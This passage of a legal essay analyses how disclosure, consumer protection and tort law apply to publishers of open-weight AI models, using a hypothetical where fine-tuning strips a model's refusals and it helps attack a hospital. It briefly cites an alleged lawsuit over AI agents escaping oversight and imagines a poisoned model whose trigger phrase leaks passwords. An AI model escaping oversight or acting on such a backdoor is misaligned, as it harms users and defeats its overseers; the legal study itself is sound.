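Consumer protection law applies to companies of any size. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception covers omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions. If a publisher writes that it "tested extensively for cybersecurity risks" but leaves out an alarming result, the statement may be true, but readers will naturally assume that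 the tests went well.

Complete silence is harder to challenge as deception. In *International Harvester* (1984), a manufacturer knew hot fuel could erupt from its tractors and had not adequately warned farmers. The Commission decided that this pure omission was not deceptive but was unfair, because the injuries were severe, farmers could not reasonably have avoided them, and a warning would have cost little by comparison.

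The case is a useful precedent against a publisher that conceals a known danger, but the farmers were International Harvester's own customers. A patient whose hospital goes offline did not choose or use the model, and the people who downloaded it may have got what they wanted. The Commission would have to persuade a court that the practice still caused substantial injury to consumers and that a warning could have prevented it.

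California's Unfair Competition Law has similar limits. In *Daugherty v. American Honda* (2006), a state appeals court held that an omission is actionable only if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the fact. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI under this law and public nuisance law over the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight" while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped.

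These are allegations about a closed developer's experiments, and the case has just begun. If the state wins, publishers of open weights will have reason to be careful about what they promise. They will learn less from the case about what happens if they promise nothing, because the deception claim is based on OpenAI's own assurances.

New York also widened its attorney general's powers over unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in 2026, according to the New York Insurance Association's *Bills on the Move*. In Europe, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions only where they affect a consumer's decision about a transaction, so it is poorly suited to weights that companies and hobbyists download for free.

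### What model cards contain

Where no statute requires more, people learn about a model largely from what its publisher chooses to put in the model card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 had any safety-specific fields and only 106 had an acceptable use policy. More popular models did not have fuller safety documentation. Documentation varied mainly by company. Meta and Google wrote more about safety than Alibaba, the Chinese publisher of the Qwen models.

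The researchers measured safety content by searching the cards for keywords, which probably overstates how much they contain. They counted 256 models whose cards mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, but the search terms for that category included "capabilit*" and "danger*", so a card that mentioned a model's "coding capabilities" would have counted.

Their more serious criticism is that many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what the publisher tested, how the model failed or what made its safeguards break down. The cards also rarely disclose which other models the publisher used in training, for instance to generate training examples. Without that information, a company building on the model cannot tell where the model's refusals came from or what weaknesses it may have inherited.

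Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card to fill these gaps. The publisher would list the models that influenced its own, describe its safety training, and report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, role-play and gradual escalation. The publisher would also state how much effort bypassing the safeguards takes, list known failures and anything it had not tested, and give a contact for safety concerns. Anyone releasing a modified version would have to update or replace the card.

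The card would be a real improvement, but it is weak on the kind of danger A found. It concentrates on where a model came from and how well it refuses harmful requests, and it makes numerical test results optional. No field is specifically for what the model can do once its refusals are removed. A could honestly complete most of the card without mentioning hospital networks, unless it chose to count them as a known failure. Adding one question about the most dangerous results from tests without safeguards would fix this.

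The card would also be voluntary, and companies that write their own safety reports have a reason to make themselves look good. Chae and colleagues suggest outside audits and checks by hosting sites, and argue that voluntary disclosure may help publishers avoid heavier regulation.

### An American and a Chinese release compared

Two major releases from 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, show how much voluntary disclosure can vary. In its technical report, Alibaba disclosed that it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens of text and described the stages of training, while OpenAI disclosed only that it used "trillions" of tokens.

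| | OpenAI's gpt-oss | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training text | Order of magnitude only | 36 trillion tokens |
| General ability scores | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal and jailbreak tests | Yes | No |
| Biology and cyberattack tests | Yes | No |
| Tests after malicious fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Usage policy | Short policy with the weights | On a website, not mentioned in the model cards |

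Someone deciding whether to offer Qwen3 to the public could learn from these documents how well it does mathematics, but not whether it would help with an attack. Alibaba may have tested for this without publishing the results.

Neither Qwen3 nor gpt-oss-120b would have triggered the stricter statutory duties. Qwen3's largest version uses 22 billion weights per token, so by the rule of thumb its main training took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. Even if every chip had run at its full rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24. Both figures are below the European threshold for presuming systemic risk and far below California's threshold. Neither law would have required that year's most detailed account of an open-weight model's dangers.

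### Would more disclosure help attackers?

If A had announced that its model could break into hospital networks once someone removed its refusals, it would have told criminals which model to download. Publishing the prompts, tools and training examples behind the result would also have saved them much of the work. The proposed safety card has the same problem because it includes a field for an effective way to bypass the safeguards.

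Attackers can test published weights themselves and need to find only one useful model, whereas a hospital's security team has no time to test every new release. A short statement that a model can help with attacks therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers, while detailed instructions help attackers more.

A publisher can give different readers different amounts of detail. The public could learn what the model can do, how serious the risk is and whether someone must remove the safeguards first. Operators could also receive signs of misuse to look for in their logs, and governments and vetted testers could see the full method. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss when it published the scores of its maliciously trained models but kept the models private.

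SB 53 and RAISE allow developers to redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted information for five years. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The European Code's model documentation form marks whether each entry is for regulators or for companies building on the model.

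The publisher makes the redactions, however, and may do so more to avoid embarrassment than to keep information from criminals. An outside auditor who could see the full document would be a useful check. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. But no fix can reach every copy of a model's weights after release, so a private warning is most useful beforehand, when operators can prepare and the publisher can still reconsider the release.

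### Firm A's omission

Whether A broke a disclosure law by omitting its finding from the documentation depends on facts about A that have little to do with the danger.

| Law | When it covers A | What A owes on its finding | Who would learn of it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large developer | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | A summary, if the danger is a catastrophic risk | The public, subject to redactions | $1 million per violation |
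| SB 53, smaller developer | Over 10^26 operations, less revenue | No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Nobody, if A stays silent | None |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | As for SB 53 | As for SB 53 | As for SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| AI Act, exempt open model | Open-source licence, no systemic risk | Nothing | Nobody | None for this omission |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Presumed over 10^25 operations | Testing, risk assessment and documentation | The AI Office, and in part companies building on the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
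| US consumer protection law | Any size | No deceptive or unfair practices | Depends on the case | Varies |

Even if A is a large developer, it has a good defence under SB 53. Its tests showed that the model helps with break-ins, and if a person directs the attack, the danger is probably not a catastrophic risk as California defines it. A would have to disclose the finding if the tests also showed that the model could carry out such attacks alone and mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage were foreseeable. The attack that injured F probably isn't a reportable incident either, unless A's licence prohibited B from removing the refusals.

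A's position is worst in Europe if its model carries systemic risk. The finding then belongs in A's risk assessment and in the documentation it keeps for the AI Office, whether or not a human directs the attack. A could be fined for hiding the finding from the regulator. It might lawfully tell only the regulator, in which case D would still not have known what it was running.

None of these AI statutes entitles F to compensation. SB 53 and RAISE leave existing legal rights and duties intact, including any duty A had to warn under court-made law, so F can still sue and try to obtain A's test results as evidence. The five-year record-keeping rule may not help F, because it covers information that a developer redacts from a published document, and A left its finding out altogether.

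## Does tort law require a warning, and what would a warning achieve?

American tort law can require a publisher to warn others of a danger it knows about, even if no disclosure statute applies and the publisher released the weights for free. Winning compensation for a missing warning is much harder than showing that one was required, because the injured person must also show that the warning would have prevented the injury. A warning that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks, for example, is unlikely to stop an attacker from using it.

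### Where the duty comes from

Judges make most American tort law, state by state. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises it in works called Restatements. These do not bind courts, but courts often adopt their wording.

Section 388 of the second Restatement of Torts (1965) covers anyone who supplies a chattel (a movable thing) for others to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm if it knew or had reason to know that the thing was likely to be dangerous in its intended use, had no reason to think the users would realise this, and did not take reasonable care to inform them. The section applies even if the supplier was not paid. In *Villanueva v. Nowlin* (1966), the Supreme Court of New Mexico applied it to a borrowed welding machine. In *Davis v. Sanderman* (1938), an Iowa court treated an earlier version of the section as the test for a man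 who had lent a machine to his neighbour as a favour.

A supplier has "reason to know" of a danger if it has information from which a reasonable person would infer the danger, but it does not have to investigate. Under Section 392, a business that supplies things to be used for its own business purposes must also take reasonable care to discover dangers, as an opinion published by Illinois Courts explains. That rule might cover a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service, although most people who download weights use them for their own purposes.

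The third Restatement, on products liability (1998), has two more rules. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without them. Section 10 covers warnings after the sale. Both apply only to those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. They don't require a sale, since a company that hands out free samples to promote its business is also a commercial distributor. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks an open release made for commercial advantage arguably counts, while one without a commercial motive almost certainly does not. Moonshot AI, which sells access to the models it publishes, is much easier to call a commercial distributor than a university laboratory.

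| Rule | Who owes the duty | Does it cover free weights? | What the supplier must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Restatement, section 388 | Anyone who supplies a thing for use | Yes, if weights are a chattel | It knew or had reason to know of the danger |
| Third Restatement, section 2(c) | Commercial sellers and distributors | Only if the release is commercial and a model is a product | The danger was foreseeable |
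| Third Restatement, section 10 | Commercial sellers and distributors | Only if the release is commercial and a model is a product | It knew or should have known after release |
| General negligence | Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm | Yes | It knew or had reason to know of the danger |

Courts have not settled whether a model is a product, and a model may not be a chattel, which is traditionally a physical object. General negligence law requires neither. Under Section 18 of a later Restatement, on physical and emotional harm (2010), failing to warn can be negligent if a warning might have reduced the risk.

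Because these duties depend so much on knowledge, a publisher might prefer not to test. Ramakrishnan warns that records of testing can help a claimant prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that liability instead brings information out, because companies that may have to pay for harm have a reason to monitor their products. Her example is drug makers, but they must submit clinical trials to a regulator before they sell anything. Most publishers of open-weight models have no comparable duty, so Ramakrishnan's worry seems more serious. Section 2(c) somewhat reduces the advantage of ignorance. In California, for instance, the risk need only have been knowable from the available scientific knowledge.

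### Who needs the warning

Under section 388, a supplier must inform the people for whose use it supplies a thing. If it fails to, it may be liable both to them and to others whom it should expect that use to endanger. A patient can therefore sue the publisher for failing to warn an operator. Warning the patient would achieve nothing, since the patient cannot secure the hospital's network.

Section 388 covers harm from the use of a thing only if the supplier provided it for that person and that manner of use. The Court of Appeals of Washington (1991) cited this limit in the case of a man who had taken a golf cart without permission. A publisher that lets anyone download its model can hardly argue that the model was not meant for a particular user, but it can argue that it never supplied the model for attacking hospitals, especially if its licence prohibits this.

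Section 2(c) can extend further, because its official commentary recognises that a seller may have to warn people other than users if they can reduce the risk. Operators are the most useful people to tell, because they can filter requests and close accounts. Modifiers need to know what their changes may expose. A host has a weaker claim to a warning under section 388 because it only stores the model, but it can display a notice on the model's page and restrict downloads. Hospital security teams might also qualify, although a publisher would probably have to reach them through a government agency or an industry group.

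### When a supplier need not warn

Tort law does not require anyone to warn of an obvious danger. In *Bojorquez v. House of Toys* (1976), a child bought a slingshot at a 7-Eleven and injured another person's eye with it. A California appeals court rejected the victim's claim that the shop and the wholesaler should have warned of the danger, because people generally know what slingshots can do. The court rejected it even though the victim, like F in the example case, was not the user.

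Most people likewise know that chatbots can help with crime, so a publisher probably need not tell them. A's finding is different because nobody can tell from looking at a file of weights that the model can help break into a hospital network. By contrast, a casual look at the welding machine in *Villanueva* would have shown that nothing covered its fan blades.

A supplier also need not warn experts about dangers generally known in their trade. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), the Supreme Court of California ruled against a certified air-conditioning technician who said that heating pipes containing refrigerant had exposed him to toxic phosgene gas. Manufacturers and technicians had generally known of the danger since as early as 1931. The court asked what trained technicians should know, whether or not this one knew it. AI engineers should know that fine-tuning can remove a model's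 refusals. They would not know how well a particular model could then attack hospitals unless someone had tested it and published the result. If an outside tester had done so, a publisher that gave no warning could argue that professionals no longer needed one.

Finally, a supplier can sometimes rely on an intermediary to pass a warning on. The leading California case is *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric had brokered sales of an especially toxic form of asbestos to Johns-Manville, a manufacturer that knew as much about asbestos as anyone. William Webb, a warehouseman who handled Johns-Manville's pipes, later developed a fatal cancer. A jury assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric and 49% to Johns-Manville. The trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric, but the Supreme Court of California held that the jury was entitled to reach it.

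To meet its duty to warn, a supplier that sells through an intermediary must either warn the intermediary or know that it is, or should be, aware of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the intermediary to warn others, so selling to an expert company was not enough by itself. The court considers how serious the risk is, how likely the intermediary is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could warn users directly. It cited an earlier case in which a maker of ski bindings had done enough by telling a rental shop which boots were incompatible and how to treat those boots. A publisher that told operators which attacks to look for could make a similar argument.

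A has no such defence, because it told nobody. Even if it had warned B, A would have had trouble relying on B to pass the warning on, because an intermediary may keep quiet about a danger if a warning would make its product less attractive. B removed the refusals on purpose and may have had little interest in publicising the consequences. A could have warned users directly in the model card at almost no cost, though B could have deleted the warning from its own version.

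### Warning someone who wants the harm

Product warnings are mainly for people who want to stay safe. In *Johnson*, the court explained that a warning lets people avoid a product or use it carefully. That can protect a technician who does not want to breathe phosgene. E is in no danger from the model and wants to cause the harm, so a warning would only help E choose a model.

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey tried to get around this problem after terrorists bombed its World Trade Center in 1993. It sued fertiliser makers, arguing among other things that they should have told their dealers to check that buyers had lawful purposes. In *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal. It found that the fertiliser was not dangerous in itself, and that manufacturers have no duty to prevent a criminal misuse entirely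 unrelated to a product's purpose.

A would rely heavily on this case. F could answer that the danger of fertiliser bombs had been public for decades, whereas A did not disclose its finding. The bombers also had to add other chemicals to make the fertiliser explode, while A's model already had the ability and B only removed the refusals. A court might still treat that removal as the step that made the model dangerous.

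The better argument for a warning is that it helps the people between the attacker and the victim. An operator could monitor for attacks, a host could restrict downloads, and a hospital could fix the weakness the model exploits. The claimant must then prove what these people would have done if warned, and how the attacker would have responded.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a warned operator would have blocked the attacker, and a 50% chance that the attacker, once blocked, would not have found another operator or an equally good model. The chance that the warning would have prevented the attack is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. A civil claimant normally has to show that the warning would more likely than not have prevented the attack, meaning a chance over 50%. Even if both chances were 70%, the result would be 49%. The more equivalent models there are, the harder this is to show, so the argument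 about marginal risk is also an argument about causation.

Courts sometimes make the first step easier to prove. As Ramakrishnan explains, many presume that people would have followed an adequate warning (the "heeding presumption"). They may also accept weaker evidence of causation when a defendant was clearly negligent. The heeding presumption makes more sense for a worker protecting his own lungs than for an operator that would lose customers by adding safeguards. It also does not establish whether a blocked attacker would have gone elsewhere.

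A claim can fail because an intermediary ignores warnings. In *O'Neal v. Celanese Corporation* (1993), a worker said he got lead poisoning while cutting up old factory machines with a torch. His employer, a salvage company, had bought the machines from Celanese under a contract that listed several hazards but not the lead paint. A jury found Celanese liable, but the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit overturned the verdict. It held that an experienced salvage company should have recognised the paint, and that the company's disregard of warnings from every source had caused the injury. An operator that advertises that its model doesn't refuse requests may be just as unlikely to act on another warning.

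F would also have to prove that the attacker used A's model. Ramakrishnan points out that this is often difficult with open weights, because the publisher has no record of use. If D kept records, they could show whether the attacker used A's model.

### Flaws found after release

Some dangers come to light only after release. Suppose a publisher learns that someone tampered with its training data, and that a certain phrase now makes the model reveal any passwords it can see. Under section 10, a commercial distributor must warn people after release if a reasonable person in its position would do so. That depends on four conditions, all of which the claimant must establish:

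- the distributor knows or reasonably should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
- it can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk;
- it can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire applied them in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012). Roderick Jenks was seriously injured in 2006 when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently did not pass the information on to colleagues. The court predicted that New Hampshire would adopt section 10 and allowed the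 claimants to present their evidence at trial. A publisher that ignores a credible report from an outside tester would have similar trouble denying that it knew.

The second condition is harder to meet for open weights. Textron knew which dealer owned the car, whereas a publisher has no list of everyone who downloaded its model. It can still find many of them, because operators advertise the models they offer, modifiers post their versions publicly, and Hugging Face lets publishers ask for contact details before a download. A publisher could reasonably be expected to warn the people it can find.

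Manufacturers have long had trouble tracing past customers. In an Iowa case about farm cultivators, the maker had delayed its warnings largely because it struggled to locate the owners. According to LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*, the state's Supreme Court held that jurors must consider the specific factors in section 10, because a general instruction about reasonableness is not enough. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) reports that the scholars who drafted the third Restatement call post-sale warning a "monster duty" with no time limit. Posting a notice is cheap for a publisher of weights, but monitoring every old model for years would cost more.

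A publisher that leaves the weights online after finding the flaw also supplies them again with each download. Section 388 could therefore require it to warn new users, even if the release is not commercial and section 10 does not apply. At a minimum, it could add a notice to the download page.

Makers of ordinary software already warn people they cannot identify. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that other companies had built into a vast number of products. Apache could not contact everyone who had a copy, but it published an advisory that listed the affected versions and offered a corrected one. The flaw also received an identifier in a public catalogue so that security teams could search for it. Many companies then had to work out which of their own products contained Log4j.

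The comparison works well for the password flaw because operators want to fix it. Until a corrected model is available, they can block the phrase and keep passwords away from the model. Anyone who fine-tuned the old weights may have to repeat that work on the new ones, so a notice should include temporary measures as well as a replacement. An advisory does much less about an ability that attackers want, because they will keep the old version.

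A reasonable notice would identify the affected versions, including modified ones the publisher knows of, and state what can go wrong, how serious it is and what users should do now. The publisher should put the notice at the top of the model card, send it to known operators and the main developers of modified versions, and ask sites that host copies to display it. The notice can leave out details that would help an attacker exploit the flaw.

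### What F and an honest operator could claim from A

F was physically injured, and A knew of the danger but told nobody. A would reply that its model refused such requests until B altered it. Sharkey argues that a manufacturer may have to warn of dangers that others add later, citing *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against makers of equipment to which others had added asbestos parts. But *DeVries* was a maritime case about equipment that needed those parts to work, whereas A's model worked without B's change. F's best answer is that A had tested this exact change and knew what it would do.

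F must then show who would have acted on a warning. E would have gone ahead despite one, and B, who set out to remove the refusals, probably would have too. C might have restricted A's original model or removed B's version, but copies could have remained elsewhere. The hospital already knew that criminals attack hospitals, so a general notice about one more dangerous model might have changed nothing. If a notice had identified the weakness the model exploited, the hospital might have fixed it in time.

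That leaves D. F's claim is weak if D sold B's version because it had no refusals. It is much stronger if D was an honest operator that had dropped other models after similar warnings, and E had no easy substitute. F should be ready to state exactly what the warning should have contained. According to the law review site Jotwell, the third Restatement's drafters have proposed requiring every claimant to do this by offering a "reasonable alternative warning".

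An honest D might even help F. In *Jenks*, the racetrack, also a defendant, wanted Textron to share the cost, so it supported the argument that Textron should have warned. If F sued D, D would have the same reason to testify that it would have blocked such attacks if A had disclosed its finding. A would point out that D benefits from that testimony.

Suppose instead that A had found the password flaw before release and told no one. An honest operator, G, then ran A's original model, and an intruder stole G's customers' passwords. G was using the model as A intended, could not have seen the flaw, and had every reason to fix it. A court could readily believe that G would have heeded a warning.

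G would have difficulty recovering its losses because they are purely financial. Section 388 covers only physical harm, and American courts generally reject negligence claims for financial losses alone, such as lost customers and the cost of an investigation. Open-source licences also usually disclaim liability. G would have a better claim if A had assured users that it had found no serious flaws, because courts more often allow compensation for financial loss when someone relied on a false statement.

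## Can the publisher be liable for what someone else does with the weights?

American law allows a claim against a publisher when someone else uses its weights to injure a person, but the claim would be hard to win. As of December 2026, no American court appears to have decided one. The lawsuits over large AI models that Ramakrishnan lists all concern services that companies run themselves, such as ChatGPT and Character.AI. F's claim against A would therefore have to rely on older cases about things like guns, drugs, books and factory machines.

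F's most straightforward claim is negligence. F would have to prove that A owed a duty of care, that A breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of the injury, and that the injury was closely enough connected to the breach (proximate cause). F must also prove harm, which is not in doubt because F was physically injured. Apart from the missing warning, F can argue that A was careless to release this model the way it did.

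### Did A owe F a duty of care?

People and companies ordinarily must take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this duty does not come from a contract. A company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so it does not matter that F never dealt with A.

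F's complaint is about A's act of publishing the weights. A would reply that nobody has a general duty to stop strangers from committing crimes, but that rule covers bystanders who fail to step in.

Courts can still decide, for policy reasons, that a whole category of defendants owes no duty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns. The court was concerned about the huge number of possible claimants and the many steps between a manufacturer and a shooting. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about whether AI developers owe a duty, much as they have about gun makers.

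F would prefer *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and his widow alleged that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with poor security. The Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to take reasonable care against its theft and misuse. F could argue that A's conduct was worse than poor security, because A gave the model to anyone who asked. But a judge might well find the model more like a car or a gun than like anthrax, because it has many ordinary uses and almost nobody outside a laboratory has a legitimate use for anthrax.

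### Was A careless?

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. A party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). The test depends on how much the precaution would have reduced that probability.

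Suppose A could have spent $2 million to delay its release for two months and give hospital security teams early access to the model. Suppose also that this would have cut the chance of a serious hospital attack using the model from 5% to 2%, and that such an attack would cause $100 million of harm. The precaution would then have prevented an average of $3 million of harm (0.03 × $100 million). That is more than the $2 million it would have cost, so A was negligent to skip it.

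The answer changes if attackers could easily have switched to another model. If the delay would have cut the chance only from 5% to 4%, it would have saved $1 million on average, and A could reasonably have decided not to delay.

By the same arithmetic, F should not argue that A ought to have kept the weights private. That would have removed the whole 5% risk, an expected loss of $5 million, but honest users might have lost $40 million of benefits. F would do better to identify a cheap precaution that A skipped. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) criticise treating AI as either "open" or "closed", and F could make a similar point, since A had several options between publishing immediately and not publishing at all.

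Nobody would know these figures so precisely in a real case, and jurors don't have to calculate anything. Under California's standard instruction, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

Jurors would also hear what other publishers do. The law professor Choi writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) that the law would expect every developer, including an unpaid hobbyist, to know what a reasonably prudent developer knows, but not to adopt research that is not yet well established. Following industry practice is no defence if the whole industry is careless. But because developers still disagree about what good practice is, Choi thinks AI may be better suited to the rule for doctors and lawyers. That rule judges them by the accepted customs of their profession.

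The professional rule would help A if most publishers still release models without worst-case tests or early access for defenders. It would be less help in defending what A did after testing. A knew that its model could help attack hospitals once someone removed the refusals, and F could ask A's managers under oath what they did with that result. A has a respectable defence if they discussed it and had good reasons to go ahead, but looks careless by almost any standard if nobody considered it.

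### Did A's carelessness cause the injury?

To establish factual cause, F must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" A's breach. F would first have to prove, possibly using D's records, that E used A's model, and then that E could not have carried out the attack without it. The latter is hard to prove because similar models are available.

F must then connect the injury to the careless part of A's conduct. Ramakrishnan calls this "tortious-aspect causation". Suppose A's only mistake was to release the model two months too early. If E attacked a year later, through a weakness that the hospital would not have found in those two months, the early release made no difference to the injury.

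Courts sometimes relax these requirements. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug, and the patient developed a rare and fatal lung disease. A federal appeals court allowed the inference that the overdose caused it. If an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, that can be enough evidence that the act caused it.

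F could argue that A's release made attacks on hospitals more likely and that one then occurred. This is much weaker evidence of causation than in *Zuchowicz*, where the disease was so rare that its appearance after an overdose suggested the overdose had caused it. Criminals regularly attack hospitals with and without AI, so the attack may have happened without A's model.

Ramakrishnan points out that this requirement gives developers a bad incentive. A publisher of weights has no usage records that could help a victim, so publishing weights can reduce a developer's risk in court even though it is the riskier way to release a model. He thinks negligence law partly corrects this, because choosing the riskier way without good reason is evidence of carelessness.

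### Does E's crime break the chain?

Proximate cause limits liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. Courts once tended to treat a later crime as breaking the chain of causation between the defendant and the injury, but most now ask whether the crime was foreseeable. Under section 449 of the second Restatement, someone else's crime does not protect a careless defendant from liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that fits no locks on its bedroom doors cannot use a burglar's crime as a defense, because the risk of burglary is what made the lack of locks careless.

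Van der Merwe and colleagues note that experts and AI companies have publicly warned about serious misuse, which makes it harder to call misuse unforeseeable. F has more specific evidence of foreseeability, because A had tested for this kind of attack.

A would stress that other people's decisions came between its release and F's injury: B removed the refusals, D sold access to the result, and E chose to attack a hospital. Choi says that courts have sometimes found hijackers foreseeable, but that a developer has a stronger argument when third parties have retrained the model and it behaves very differently. The meaning of "foreseeable" is also flexible, and van der Merwe and colleagues observe that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think liability would be unfair. The court that dismissed the World Trade Center claim against fertiliser makers may have had a similar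 concern.

### When does B's modification relieve A?

Courts have decided product cases about removed safety features for decades. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a plastic-moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew this customer altered such machines. New York's highest court still ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer who sells a safe product is not responsible when someone else makes it dangerous by substantially altering it, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration.

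That weakens F's case, because B altered the model in roughly the way the employer altered the gate. But the same court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) that a manufacturer may still have to warn about the danger of removing a guard. In that case, a teenager had lost a hand in a meat grinder whose guard was missing. In New York, then, B's modification might defeat F's claim about the model's design but not the claim about the missing warning.

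Other states hold manufacturers liable more readily. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), New Jersey's highest court held that a manufacturer can remain liable after a substantial alteration if the alteration was foreseeable and the original design contributed to the injury. A knew that people remove models' refusals and that its own model became dangerous when they did.

A's liability also depends on what B changed. If B only removed the refusals, the ability to attack hospitals came from A. If the model had been unable to attack anything until B trained it on thousands of examples of successful break-ins, A would have a very good defence in most states. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that negligently fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He doubts that any court would hold the developer liable for a resulting misdiagnosis unless the developer had some reason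 to expect the university to be careless.

A court might need experts to tell these cases apart. They could test A's original model, B's version, and a copy of the original with its refusals removed but no other training. If that copy is as good at attacking hospital networks as B's version, B probably added very little capability. Since A published the weights, F's experts could run this test themselves.

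### Why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence

Many legal scholars prefer strict liability for AI developers, at least for some harms. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for liability, and several of his reasons concern open weights.

Ramakrishnan first argues that strict liability doesn't account for benefits the developer does not receive. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, though the same lessons help thousands of honest students. Developers would then have reason to remove useful abilities, especially from open-weight models, whose publishers earn little from most of their users. Ramakrishnan lists independent safety research and less concentrated market power among the benefits. He thinks it might even become desirable to publish a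 model with strong hacking abilities if it helps defenders more than attackers.

Negligence also covers more situations than product liability does, including the theft of weights from a developer and releases with no commercial motive. Extending product liability to non-commercial releases could make the wrong people liable, because everyone in a product's commercial chain can be liable for a defect. A hobbyist who puts a free model into a small public application might then be as liable as the company that trained it.

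Another argument concerns harms too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion with the first method and $5 trillion with the second. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the first method. Under negligence, choosing the first might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and so save it from bankruptcy.

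Finally, Ramakrishnan thinks product law has jurors judge the wrong thing, a product's design. Developers largely discover a model's weights through automated training instead of designing them. F's real complaint is about A's decisions after testing, which a negligence claim addresses directly.

Gabriel Weil, another law professor, favours strict liability for unusually dangerous AI development. He argues that negligence covers only a developer's failure to take enough precautions, so it cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it knowingly sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

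Ramakrishnan seems right that negligence law can cover a decision to release a model. But *Lance* would not help F much, because many people can use A's model safely. Weil's argument also faces a legal obstacle, because courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to those who sell a dangerous thing rather than use it. Dangerous abilities will also look less abnormal as more models acquire them.

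The flexibility that Ramakrishnan values could also work against people like F. He suggests that judges may need to screen misuse claims especially carefully, and should often dismiss them early. He calls the view that developers should never be liable for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but leaves open how far their liability should extend. He also proposes letting jurors infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions. That would not help F, because the model did what E asked.

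### Does it matter that A gave the weights away?

Publishers of free software have rarely faced negligence claims. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) attributes this to ideology, licence terms and practical obstacles, such as contributors often being scattered and anonymous. None of these gives publishers legal immunity. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that people who assume open-source AI is exempt from liability are relying on the discredited idea of charitable immunity.

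Charitable immunity once protected organisations such as charity hospitals from liability to people they had carelessly injured. American courts began to abandon it in the 1940s, and most states have since abolished or restricted it. Choi argues that generosity and public benefit do not remove the reasons for requiring care. An injured patient needs compensation whether or not the person who injured them was being generous.

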